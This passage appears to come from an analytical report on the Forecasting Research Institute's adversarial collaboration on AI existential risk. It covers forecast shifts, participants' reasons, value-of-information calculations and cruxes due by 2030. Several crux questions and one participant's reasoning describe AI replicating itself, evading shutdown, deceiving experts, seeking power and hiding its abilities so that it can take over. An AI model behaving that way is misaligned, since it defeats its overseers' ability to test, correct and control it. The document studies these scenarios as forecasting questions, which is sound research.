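Most of the discussion took place in writing on a forum. Moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one person from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then tried to think of cruxes, usually with a moderator steering the conversation and asking follow-up questions.

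FRI moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls, so the average participant spent roughly three hours talking with three or four of the 11 people on the other side. The calls were the most direct remedy for the tournament's unguided discussions, but they took up only about 4% of the median skeptic's time on the project and 10% of the median concerned participant's. Much of the remaining time went to proposing and forecasting possible cruxes. Participants and staff proposed about 250, and FRI turned the most promising into questions, most of them meant to take about ten minutes each.

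FRI asked for three to ten hours a week, or 24 to 80 hours in total, and paid for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, or about four hours a week, including time spent filling in forecasts. The skeptics' extra reading accounts for some of the difference. Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that the skeptics may have been more conscientious, because they spent longer on each question, met deadlines more often and wrote more emails. The concerned participants may just have been busier, since many of them worked on AI and the spring of 2023 was an eventful time in the field.

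### How far the forecasts moved

The table gives each group's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | When | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptic | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

(The individual forecasts that FRI published give a final mean of 23.4% for the concerned group, slightly below the figure in its own summary.)

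The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and their ratio fell from 250 to 167. This is some convergence, but with 11 people in a group, the median is one person's forecast. In the concerned group, the same person had the median forecast both times, and if they had not lowered it from 25% to 20%, the group's median would still have been 25%. The skeptics moved towards the concerned group by the median but away from it by the mean, which fell because their two highest forecasts came down.

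Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, five kept them and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one made no change. The remaining skeptic's forecast rose only because a typing error was corrected. The mistyped figure had also set the bottom of the group's opening range. Half of the 22 participants moved towards the other side, and four moved away from it. Most of the changes were small compared with the distance between the groups. Relative to where they started, though, the two groups moved by about the same amount. The odds implied by the skeptics' median forecast rose by a fifth, and the odds implied by the concerned group's median fell by a quarter.

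FRI also asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptic group's was 1%. The ratio between the groups is much smaller than for existential catastrophe, so part of their disagreement is about whether enough people would survive for humanity to recover. But the gap in percentage points is wider, at 31, so most of the disagreement must be about something else. A skeptic with the alias Blake, who gave 1.5%, pointed out that the wording was broad and would probably include deaths from a virus that a terrorist used AI to design, or from a nuclear war that started because AI upset the balance of power.

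### What participants said had changed their minds

Each of the six concerned participants who came down had a chance to explain why.

| Start | End | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on AI taking over without humanity dying out |
| 60% | 30% | Greater awareness of the risk in recent months |
| 25% | 20% | People had reacted more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Modern humans' effect on other human species looked less deadly than expected |
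| 21% | 18% | Had not previously allowed for regulation |
| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

The six reductions add up to 55 percentage points, more than half of which came from one participant who dropped from 60% to 30%. GPT-4 had just come out when the collaboration began, and regulators and the public were starting to respond. This participant wrote that the change in public opinion, including a statement signed by many of the field's leading figures, had made governments and companies more likely to slow down or stop dangerous research. Rosenberg and colleagues count three of the six participants as crediting such responses, and those three account for 38 of the 55 points.

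The third of these, the participant who went from 21% to 18%, is a doubtful case. They said they had thought harder about regulation, which their original model of the risk had largely left out. News could have prompted that, but so could the debate, because the skeptics kept stressing that societies react to danger. People are also not very good at knowing why they changed their minds. FRI had no comparison group of similar people who made the same forecasts in April and again in late May without discussing them with anyone. Such a group would have shown how far the news alone lowered forecasts.

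Only the participant who went from 65% to 55% clearly attributed the change to the discussions. The forum and the quick forecasts had persuaded them to give 10% to a future in which AI takes over and humans don't soon die out. The AI might need time to use up the earth's resources, for instance, or might keep some people alive to trade with distant aliens. This participant was no more hopeful than before, having moved ten points to a different terrible outcome that the Forecasting Research Institute's question did not count. A reader commenting on the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* makes a related point. The reader shares most of the concerned group's probabilities but found the focus on extinction confusing, because they think extinction is perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. Some of the changes in the concerned group's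 forecasts may therefore reflect little change in how worried its members were.

The skeptics' reasons for changing their forecasts came more from the exercise itself. One raised a forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly because they noticed that a collapse beginning before 2100 would count even if the last people died much later. While preparing for a call, they worked out that world output would probably fall below $1 trillion only if at least 85% of the population died. They lowered the forecast to 0.2%, partly for this reason and partly because they had come to think that separate military AI systems might defend against a rogue one. Another skeptic raised their forecast after a conversation about instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. They later lowered it by more than they had raised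 it, because they expected regulation to stifle open-source research and slow progress.

The neatest piece of reasoning came from someone who had started at one in a hundred million. On a call, this skeptic guessed that events over the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. They then realised that their forecast must already be too low. Let *p* be today's forecast and suppose it has an even chance of staying the same or rising to *k* times its present value. The expected future forecast is

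½ *p* + ½ *kp*

which is greater than *p* whenever *k* is greater than 1. A consistent forecaster can't expect to become more worried on average without being more worried now. The skeptic multiplied the forecast by ten, and later by ten again "with frankly very little in the way of logic". After a hundredfold increase, the forecast was still only one in a million.

### Could each side state the other's case?

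In a survey at the end, FRI asked everyone to name the three best arguments put forward by each side. FRI grouped the answers and compared the arguments each side listed for its own position with those its opponents listed for it. The lists largely match. Both groups reported, for example, that skeptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, and that concerned participants think nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe.

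Some arguments are missing, however. The skeptics said there was too little evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 was too soon for such dangerous systems. FRI's summary of what the concerned group said on the skeptics' behalf has no heading for either point. When the skeptics presented the concerned group's case, they left out the claim that humanity's survival would also require many things to go right. They also put much more emphasis than the concerned group did on the argument that one should prepare for a disaster even if it is unlikely. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 0.1% could fully accept that argument, so it does little to explain why anyone would say 20%.

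Group lists also make it hard to tell what any one person understood. Some of FRI's headings rest on a quotation from a single participant, so the list would be the same even if ten other people had missed the point. FRI's own staff decided which answers matched. For a stricter test, they could have mixed real and imitation arguments, removed the names, and asked members of each side to pick out the ones their opponents had written. Blake might have done well on this test, because when asked for the concerned group's arguments, Blake wrote in character and complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness" on instrumental convergence.

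Someone could get a perfect score and still not understand why others find an argument compelling. A philosophy student can set out the ontological argument for God's existence in terms a believer would endorse and remain unmoved, either because they have found the flaw or because they learned the steps without seeing their appeal. The difference would be more likely to show if the student had to answer new objections as a believer would. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there may be a deeper level of understanding than summary requires, and that it may take longer to reach.

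FRI asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether that group had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied, and one was dissatisfied. Of the 11 concerned participants, six were satisfied or very satisfied, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. In further comments, some people said that the other group misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

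Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as "moderate" evidence against the idea that poor engagement or misunderstanding explains the gap, but in their conclusion they call it "strong". "Moderate" seems right. The skeptics did a great deal of work, and it is no longer plausible that most of them had never encountered the case for worry, but there is much weaker evidence that each person understood why the other side found its best argument convincing.

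Karger is more confident. In his 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and asks whether anyone thinks 1,000 hours would have made them agree. He knows of no evidence that it would. His range fits the skeptics better than the concerned group, whose median was 31 hours. Nobody has tried 1,000 hours, so there is no evidence against it either. FRI lists some less demanding things to try, such as meeting in person, giving participants research assistants, and working with a smaller group of people who get on especially well.

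### Explanations for the small movement

FRI chose people who disagreed strongly, which Karger acknowledges made the gap larger than the tournament's. This selection probably also made the gap harder to close. The skeptics had already heard months of argument in the tournament and still put extinction below 1%. Anyone those arguments had persuaded to go higher would not have qualified. Most of the concerned participants worked on AI risk or close to it, and had presumably met the common objections before. The collaboration therefore provides little evidence of how an undecided person would respond to the same eight weeks.

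In 2025 the FRI team published a paper on this work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*. The paper keeps the central finding that neither group changed its long-run estimates much, and the team calls for tests on other samples of experts and on subjects other than AI. The paper differs from the 2024 report mainly in emphasis, with a subtitle that refers to the limits of adversarial collaboration rather than its potential and pitfalls.

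Selection can also produce movement that looks like persuasion. If someone's very low forecast partly reflects a passing mood or a hasty guess, their next one will probably be a little higher, even if they haven't talked to anyone. The reverse is true of a very high forecast. This could explain some of the five-point narrowing.

Participants may also have reasoned well from different starting points. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic has to multiply the odds by about 208, which requires evidence 208 times more likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not. Eight independent considerations that each doubled the odds would be just enough. But most of the arguments in the collaboration were already familiar to the people hearing them, and several depend on one another, so their effects can't simply be multiplied. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly say that discussions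 and online comments gave participants little new evidence about what AI will do.

The fact that 11 informed people held the opposite view was a different kind of evidence. One skeptic doubled a forecast because most people's were higher, citing the "wisdom of the crowds", but had already cut it by much more than that and finished below where they had started. Few others mentioned the spread of opinion as a reason to change their forecasts. That is reasonable for people with good grounds to trust their own group's judgment more, but both groups thought they had such grounds, and at most one could have been right.

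Motivated reasoning could account for this. Kahneman thought people usually believe the reasons they give because they already believe the conclusion, so he expected even successful adversarial collaborations to change few minds. He cites experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross in which people guessed which suicide notes were genuine. Those who were told they had guessed well came to think of themselves as more empathetic, and they still did after the experimenters told them that there had been a mix-up and the feedback meant nothing.

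Kahneman had a similar experience. He publicly retracted a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* after later studies discredited much of the priming research it described, then noticed that his view of how the mind works hadn't changed at all. In politics and religion, he thought, people mostly believe what those they love and trust believe. Both groups in the collaboration had allegiances of this kind. Many concerned participants had colleagues and friends who shared their fears, and superforecasters have built a reputation on distrusting dramatic stories about the future. If Kahneman is right, someone's forecast might not change even after a moderator helped them answer every objection on the list.

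Some of the evidence doesn't fit this account well. Three concerned participants said they had lowered their forecasts because of encouraging news about regulation or the prospects for it, which people protecting a belief that AI is dangerous should have found a way to dismiss. Rosenberg and colleagues also note that members of the concerned group had often said particular new policies would barely affect their forecasts, yet a few of them moved a long way when politicians merely began to pay attention. Kahneman's adversaries agreed that a result would count against them and then found a reason why it didn't, whereas these participants seem to have underestimated how much a development would affect them.

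With 22 participants and no comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much each explanation contributed. Selection and different starting points would roughly account for the result even if everyone reasoned perfectly, so the small change in forecasts is weak evidence of bias. It is also weak evidence that either side's arguments are bad, because good arguments that participants had already taken into account would also have changed the forecasts little.

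### Other adversarial collaborations

The outcome looks fairly ordinary beside those of other adversarial collaborations. Of the 29 scholars Isch and colleagues questioned, about 34% said without qualification that beliefs had shifted. In FRI's study, 15 of the 22 participants (68%) changed their forecast for some reason other than a typing error. That is twice the scholars' rate, partly because FRI recorded a number before and after, so a skeptic who went from 0.05% to 0.07% counts as having changed. Isch and colleagues asked people to recall what had happened, and a scholar would be unlikely to report so small a shift. Their question also covered changes in either party's views.

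The scholars' projects were probably friendlier, too. Twenty-seven of the 29 scholars would do it again, nine of them with reservations, and when asked about conflict, they most often said there had been none. Five complained that their adversary had not changed their views enough in response to the results. An arbiter who had worked on several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but said the results so far had not justified it, because both sides usually turned out to have exaggerated.

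The scholars had designed studies together and could argue over data that neither side had when it took its position. FRI's participants had no comparable results, because the questions they wrote would not resolve for years. The closest thing to a new result during those eight weeks was the public reaction to GPT-4, which came from outside the project.

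## Conditional forecasts: which events by 2030 would change minds

FRI tested whether the two groups disagreed about existential risk because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If, for example, the concerned participants thought AI would soon be able to copy itself and evade control, and the skeptics would be just as worried if they saw that happen, then the argument would be largely settled by 2030. FRI asked participants how likely an event was by 2030, and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened. For the median pair of opponents, the question expected to narrow the gap most would close only about 5% of it.

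### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

FRI considered roughly 250 ideas from the collaboration and some from a parallel project. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews in which 21 experts and three superforecasters named events that would shift their estimates of AI risk.

Every two weeks, FRI's staff picked about 11 of the most promising ideas and quickly turned them into ten-minute "flash" questions, 33 in all. Staff worded another four questions more carefully and asked participants to spend about an hour on each. Three of these largely overlapped with a flash question. The fourth, on whether world output will grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, was the only one of the 37 with a date later than 2030.

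For each crux, participants gave three probabilities: that existential catastrophe happens (*U*), that the crux happens (*C*), and that *U* happens if *C* does. FRI calculated the probability of *U* if *C* does not happen:

P(*U* | not *C*) = [P(*U*) − P(*C*) × P(*U* | *C*)] ÷ [1 − P(*C*)]

This follows from the rule that today's forecast must equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts one might hold later, the same rule that led one skeptic to multiply a forecast by ten after a call. Under this rule, people with low forecasts can't think a large increase is likely. If someone at 0.1% sees a chance *q* of learning something that would move them above 1%, today's forecast must be at least *q* × 1%, so *q* can't be more than 10%. It can be that high only if the forecast would fall to zero in every other case. If it would fall only to 0.05%, *q* can be at most about 5%. A skeptic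 who doesn't expect the next few years to change their forecast much is therefore not necessarily closed-minded.

Most answers followed the rule. Of 647 sets of forecasts, FRI dropped six that were still inconsistent after it asked for revisions, and another seven that implied existential catastrophe was either impossible or certain if the crux did not happen.

The table gives the median answers from 2023. "Risk if yes" is the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 if the event happens. For the three subjects that FRI covered twice, the figures come from the in-depth version.

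| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Risk if yes: concerned | Risk if yes: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | | | | |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.20% |
| AI solves the Collatz conjecture or an open Hilbert or Millennium problem | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
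| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% |
| Computing needed for a top benchmark score falls 100-fold in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% |
| AI-controlled robot assembles a complex model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 25% | 0.20% |
| AI alone produces five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 20% | 5% | 21% | 0.20% |
| **Dangerous behaviour and harm** | | | | |
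| Evaluators find AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1.00% |
| Leading model proves capable of sustained deception of experts | 15% | 5% | 18% | 0.22% |
| Developers try to disable a $10 million AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.20% |
| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence | 65% | 14% | 21% | 0.15% |
| AI causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 17% | 3% | 32% | 0.25% |
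| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.30% |
| AI, on its own initiative, sways a democratic election | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1.00% |
| AI features in most top cyberattacks, and a breach hurts 100 people | 20% | 10% | 21% | 0.12% |
| **Policy, politics and the economy** | | | | |
| US implements five of 12 proposed AI policies | 36% | 50% | 18% | 0.10% |
| US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |
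| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | 9% | 0.09% |
| AI safety body includes the US and China | 25% | 15% | 17% | 0.10% |
| Corporate AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
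| Armed conflict between China and Taiwan | 30% | 25% | 22% | 0.20% |
| 15% of Americans name AI as the country's main problem | 5% | 5% | 25% | 0.13% |
| One US party's voters are twice as likely to prioritise AI | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.12% |
| One of the top four AI laboratories is in a non-democracy | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 0.18% |
| Technology and communications exceed 70% of the S&P 500 | 20% | 1% | 24% | 0.12% |
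| **Research and expert opinion** | | | | |
| Theoretical solution to alignment wins wide agreement | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Capable language model that provably never describes violence | 10% | 5% | 8% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1.00% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
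| 40% of experts in other fields accept instrumental convergence | 50% | 30% | 21% | 0.13% |

Alignment here means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Comparing "risk if yes" with the group's overall median can mislead, because the medians in a row may come from different people and as few as five concerned participants answered some flash questions. On the question about US parties, for example, the concerned group's medians were 30% if yes and 17% if no, but its median participant would not have changed their forecast.

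### Measuring how much an answer would matter

Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a crux to change their own forecast. It depends on how likely the event is and how much it would change the forecast. Two escalating AI disasters would raise the median skeptic's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the skeptics gave such disasters only a 1 in 400 chance, so this crux had low VOI for them.

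FRI measures the size of a change from *b* to *a* with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*K*(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log[(1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)]

Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. *K* is then the improvement they should expect from answering *a* instead of *b*, if *a* is correct. VOI is the average of *K* over the two possible answers:

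VOI = P(*C*) × *K*(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × *K*(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*))

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% and the chance of the crux happening at 35%, and would raise the risk to 28% if it happened. Their implied forecast if it doesn't happen is 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, *K* is 0.00797 for a yes and 0.00267 for a no, so VOI is 0.0045. Because that number is hard to interpret alone, FRI divides it by the VOI of the best conceivable question, whether AI causes an existential catastrophe. For this forecaster that maximum is 0.217, so the crux has 2.1% of the maximum VOI.

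Dividing *K* by its maximum matters a great deal for skeptics. Someone at 0.1% already feels nearly certain, so their maximum is only 0.0034, about a seventieth of the maximum for someone at 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But *K* is almost nine times larger for the second move, and the first counts for more only after the division.

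Value of discrimination (VOD) applies the same idea to the gap between two people. FRI adds the divergences in both directions, *K*(*a*, *b*) + *K*(*b*, *a*), which simplifies to

*D* = (*a* − *b*) × log(odds of *a* ÷ odds of *b*)

and then calculates how much *D* should shrink:

VOD = *D* now − [*p* × *D* if yes + (1 − *p*) × *D* if no]

Here *p* is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux. A positive VOD means they should disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative one means they should disagree more.

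A crux can have a very high VOD. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if economic growth took off by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree almost entirely about whether growth will take off. The first gives it a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning the answer should remove 99.3% of their disagreement. If the collaboration's two groups had disagreed mainly about the next seven years, FRI should have found questions with a VOD close to that.

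### The question that would narrow the gap most

The best candidate was whether ARC Evals or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild", or in a realistic simulation. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests whether such models could be catastrophically dangerous. Counting both its flash and in-depth versions, this question was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant. The runner-up, on whether AI will write and deploy better AI software without being asked, was the strongest for only seven.

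Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for the median pair, the skeptic Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

FRI combines their chances of a yes by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Blake's odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315/0.685, or 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.17%. The expected gap is then

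0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

This is about one point, or 4.5%, smaller than today's gap. FRI published slightly different figures: a gap of 21.48 points and a reduction of 5.35%. The 5.35% is the expected fall in the logarithmic measure *D*, from 0.493 to 0.466. FRI took that percentage off the original 22.7 points to get 21.48, which is therefore close to the average of the two possible gaps but not equal to it.

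A finding by 2030 that AI had these abilities would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If there were no such finding, Yael's forecast would fall by 3.5 points and the gap would narrow. The same is broadly true of the groups. Concerned participants would be somewhat reassured by several more years of progress in which these abilities had not appeared.

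Even this modest narrowing depends on the compromise value of *p*. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael can't consistently expect to become less worried on average and Blake's forecast barely changes. If Blake's 15% is right, the gap should shrink to 20.9 points. The crux is convergent for this pair because Blake thinks a worrying event is less likely than Yael does, although the two disagree about how worrying it would be.

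Blake was unusual among the skeptics on this question, as eight of the 11 put the probability of a yes at 4% or less, and the median was 1%. Blake thought evaluators might be able to push a model into such behaviour during tests, and would have given a far lower figure for a model doing these things unprompted. Other skeptics thought a yes would be more significant. Kim, who imagined a self-copying program that hides and pursues a secret goal, would have gone from 0.02% to 5%, and Gus from 0.5% to 5%. The median skeptic would have moved from 0.1% to 1%, according to the main results, though an appendix gives 0.25%.

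FRI also calculated how much the skeptics would learn if the concerned group were right about each event's probability. On this question, that assumption raises the skeptics' median VOI about 120-fold. The two groups could therefore bet on the question, since the concerned group should expect the skeptics to be much more surprised than the skeptics expect to be.

A yes from METR could alarm most of the skeptics but reassure some of the most worried participants. Five of the concerned participants would have raised their forecasts by five to 20 points, but Ume would have dropped from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a misaligned system able to do all three things would probably either hide its abilities or use them to take over, so one that openly demonstrated them to its testers would more likely be aligned. Zoe would also have been a little less worried, because such a finding would show that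 people were testing carefully.

### A question that would widen the gap

FRI also asked whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their probability of existential catastrophe from AI had halved. The median pair on this question was Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%.

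Riley gave a yes a 20% chance and would then have fallen to 15%, which implies 33.75% if the answer is no. Claire gave a yes 1% and would not have moved either way. Their combined chance of a yes is 4.8%, so the expected gap is

0.048 × 15 + 0.952 × 33.75 = 32.9 points

The gap starts at 30 points, so the question is expected to widen it by almost three. FRI's logarithmic measure rises by 10.33%, and applying that percentage to the original gap gives the published figure of 33.1 points. (Claire's forecast seems to be the one its author later corrected from a typing error to 0.0001%. The correction would change the result only slightly, to 10.8%.)

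With Riley's estimate of 20%, the expected gap is exactly 30 points. It is wider in FRI's calculation because Claire thinks the good news is less likely. A crux will therefore tend to look convergent when skeptics think a worrying event is less likely than concerned experts do, and divergent when skeptics think a reassuring event is less likely. The ranking by VOD fits this pattern, with most of the alarming events near the top and the pause, the fall in investment and the solution to alignment near the bottom.

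The two questions on US policy show how fragile these results can be. Both drew on a list of 12 ideas by Luke Muehlhauser, published by Open Philanthropy. In the flash version, the skeptics' median forecast was a 15% chance that the government would be implementing at least four of them by 2030. In the in-depth version, it was a 50% chance for at least five. These forecasts are inconsistent, because a government that has implemented five ideas has also implemented four. The concerned group's forecasts, 65% and 36%, were consistent. The flash question was the second most divergent of those resolving by 2030, while the in-depth one was very slightly convergent.

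### Each group's most informative questions

These are the five questions resolving by 2030 with the highest median VOI in each group. The percentages are shares of the maximum.

| Concerned group | Share | Skeptic group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 2.43% | Superforecasters' median reaches 5% | 1.15% |
| Major powers at war | 2.04% | Superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction | 0.45% |
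| METR finding, in-depth version | 1.35% | AI sways an election | 0.03% |
| METR finding, flash version | 1.74% | Developers disable a power-seeking AI | 0.04% |
| Solution to alignment | 1.51% | US–China safety body | 0.03% |

(The growth question for 2070 was worth far more to the concerned group, at 8.93%.)

No question appears in both lists. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups are uncertain about different things, and that investigating one group's uncertainties would do little to persuade the other. This fits the participants' debate, in which the concerned group wanted to know whether anyone could control a powerful AI, while many skeptics doubted that it could kill everyone or would seek power.

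But the lack of overlap depends on how one ranks the questions. If the skeptics' list is ordered by share of the maximum instead, the METR question comes second at 0.90% and its flash version fifth, and both are also in the concerned group's top five. FRI also repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the participants, allowing repeats, and found that most of the skeptics' ranking was noise. Even their top question beat each of the others in only about three quarters of these samples. The concerned group's top few questions kept their ranks much more consistently.

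McCaslin and colleagues found a similar but weaker contrast. In their small samples, superforecasters and experts both found questions about concrete harm from AI informative, but superforecasters cared less about alignment. Their results also help in judging whether a figure such as 1% or 2% is low. Eight superforecasters rated the new questions alongside popular ones from public forecasting sites. The best popular question averaged 0.28% of the maximum. The best new question resolving by 2030, about AI systems depriving large numbers of people of rights or property, averaged 3.55%. One person can heavily influence an average of eight, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the collaboration's medians, but they suggest its questions were not unusually poor.

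Questions were also more informative when chosen for each participant individually. Each participant's best question would remove a median of 5.29% of their uncertainty in the concerned group and 9.53% among the skeptics. For a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%, 5.29% is like learning whether an event with a one-in-five chance will happen, when their estimate would fall to about 6% if it did and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These figures are probably too high, since picking the largest of more than 30 hasty answers tends to pick out mistakes. They also don't measure whether a question would bring opponents closer together.

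Six questions had no value for the median participant in either group:

- whether US growth would average 4%
- whether AI alone would produce review articles and hit apps
- whether the US would require testing before deployment
- whether AI would divide voters by party
- whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of instrumental convergence
- whether experts in other fields would accept the idea

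Some of these are surprising, since arguments about AI often involve its effect on economic growth. Several participants noted that 4% growth would not be extraordinary by past standards, and many saw no clear link between growth and risk. The questions on instrumental convergence probably failed because of their wording, since participants found the idea itself important. Ume thought a demonstration would be easy to produce, and Wesley, another concerned participant, said the outcome depended entirely on who judged it.

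The two groups differed more on the testing requirement than on any other question. The concerned group gave it an 80% chance and the skeptics 10%, but learning the answer would not have changed the median participant's forecast in either group. Sharp disagreement about what governments will do by 2030 can have little to do with why people disagree about 2100.

### Why each side would follow its own experts

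For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would also have learned something from a change among superforecasters, worth 0.43% of its maximum. A change among alignment researchers was worth nothing to the median skeptic, and seven of the nine skeptics who answered would have kept their forecast the same. Gus explained that these researchers think very differently, and that if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure a change in their views should change his.

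This could be deference, with people adopting the opinions of those they respect or want to agree with. It could also be a reasonable use of information, because if people whose judgment you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something has probably happened that would persuade you too. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but they could not separate the two.

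The sizes of the expected changes give their view some support. The skeptics considered a world in which the median superforecaster had reached at least 5%. Someone who deferred to that group would also go to about 5%, but the median skeptic would have gone only to 1%. The concerned participants considered a world in which leading researchers had halved their estimates, and the participants' own median would have fallen by more than half, from 25% to 6%. They were probably imagining the breakthrough that could have caused such a change. Riley's drop from 30% to 15% looks the most like copying, though it is equally consistent with learning from the news.

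Another, more mundane reason the superforecaster question scored so well is that most of the skeptics were superforecasters from the tournament, and the question was about a new survey of that group in 2030. A skeptic who imagined the group's median rising more than tenfold was partly imagining that people who thought like them, and perhaps they themselves, had become worried.

However, information can't fully explain why the other side's change of mind would have so little effect on participants' forecasts. If researchers who had spent years warning about AI became much less worried, that would seem to be some evidence, even to someone who had always thought them too worried. A skeptic can reply that these researchers might change their minds for reasons as unconvincing as their present ones. This is consistent, but it means that the skeptic has already decided whose reasoning to trust.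 FRI could have tested for deference by asking participants what they would forecast if their peers had changed their minds for reasons that the participants had read and found weak.

Other leading cruxes also rely on the judgment of trusted people. A panel of superforecasters would decide the skeptics' second question, about lethal technology. Experts chosen by the concerned team would decide whether anyone had solved alignment. If they decided someone had, the concerned group would put the risk at 2%, while the skeptics would stay at 0.1%. Using a panel avoids having to define a solution in advance, but its verdict can't resolve much of the disagreement if only one side trusts it.

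### How solid the conditional forecasts are

The hour-long forecasts sometimes contradicted the ten-minute ones. The concerned group's median risk given two escalating AI disasters was 37% in the ten-minute version, well above the group's starting point, but 17% in the hour-long version, below the starting point. One participant thought such disasters would mean a 90% chance of existential catastrophe. Another thought 6%, presumably because people can react to a disaster by bringing the technology under control. Each group had 11 or fewer people answering, so if one or two of them interpret the question differently, the median can fall instead of rise.

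The calculated forecasts are less reliable still when an event seems likely. Suppose someone puts the risk at 25% and gives a new law an 80% chance of passing. If their forecast would stay at 25% after the law passed, it must also stay at 25% if the law didn't pass. But if they carelessly answer 24% for the first case, the formula gives 29% for the second, so a one-point error in their own forecast becomes a four-point error in the one FRI calculated.

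Participants could also read "if this happens" in two ways. They could estimate the effect of the event with everything else unchanged, or consider what else would probably be true in a world where it had happened. A testing law might make AI safer, but governments might pass one only because AI had already done something frightening. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most people took the second approach, so a higher forecast of risk if a law passes doesn't mean that the forecaster opposes the law. Two people could also appear to disagree about what an event means because they are picturing different events that would both resolve the question as yes. Someone who fears AI may imagine a system resisting a government's attempts to switch it off, while someone who doesn't may imagine a harmless technicality.

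FRI did not ask how forecasts would change if several of these events happened. The 5% from METR's finding and the smaller contributions of other cruxes cannot simply be added up, because the events overlap. For example, a model that can replicate itself is also more likely to be able to write its own successor. But several surprises together could matter far more than any of them alone. The median skeptic would have moved to 1% after a finding by METR and to 1.3% after two escalating disasters. Asking the skeptics for a forecast if both happened might have revealed the most about their views.

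## A survey of longer horizons: agreement over a thousand years, disagreement about this century

The questions about events by 2030 explained little of the gap between the two groups, so the gap may come from what they expect to happen later. At a participant's suggestion, FRI surveyed all 22 people about AI's effects by 2100 and over the next thousand years. The survey also covered harms well short of extinction, which the main question left out.

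### Eleven futures for 2100

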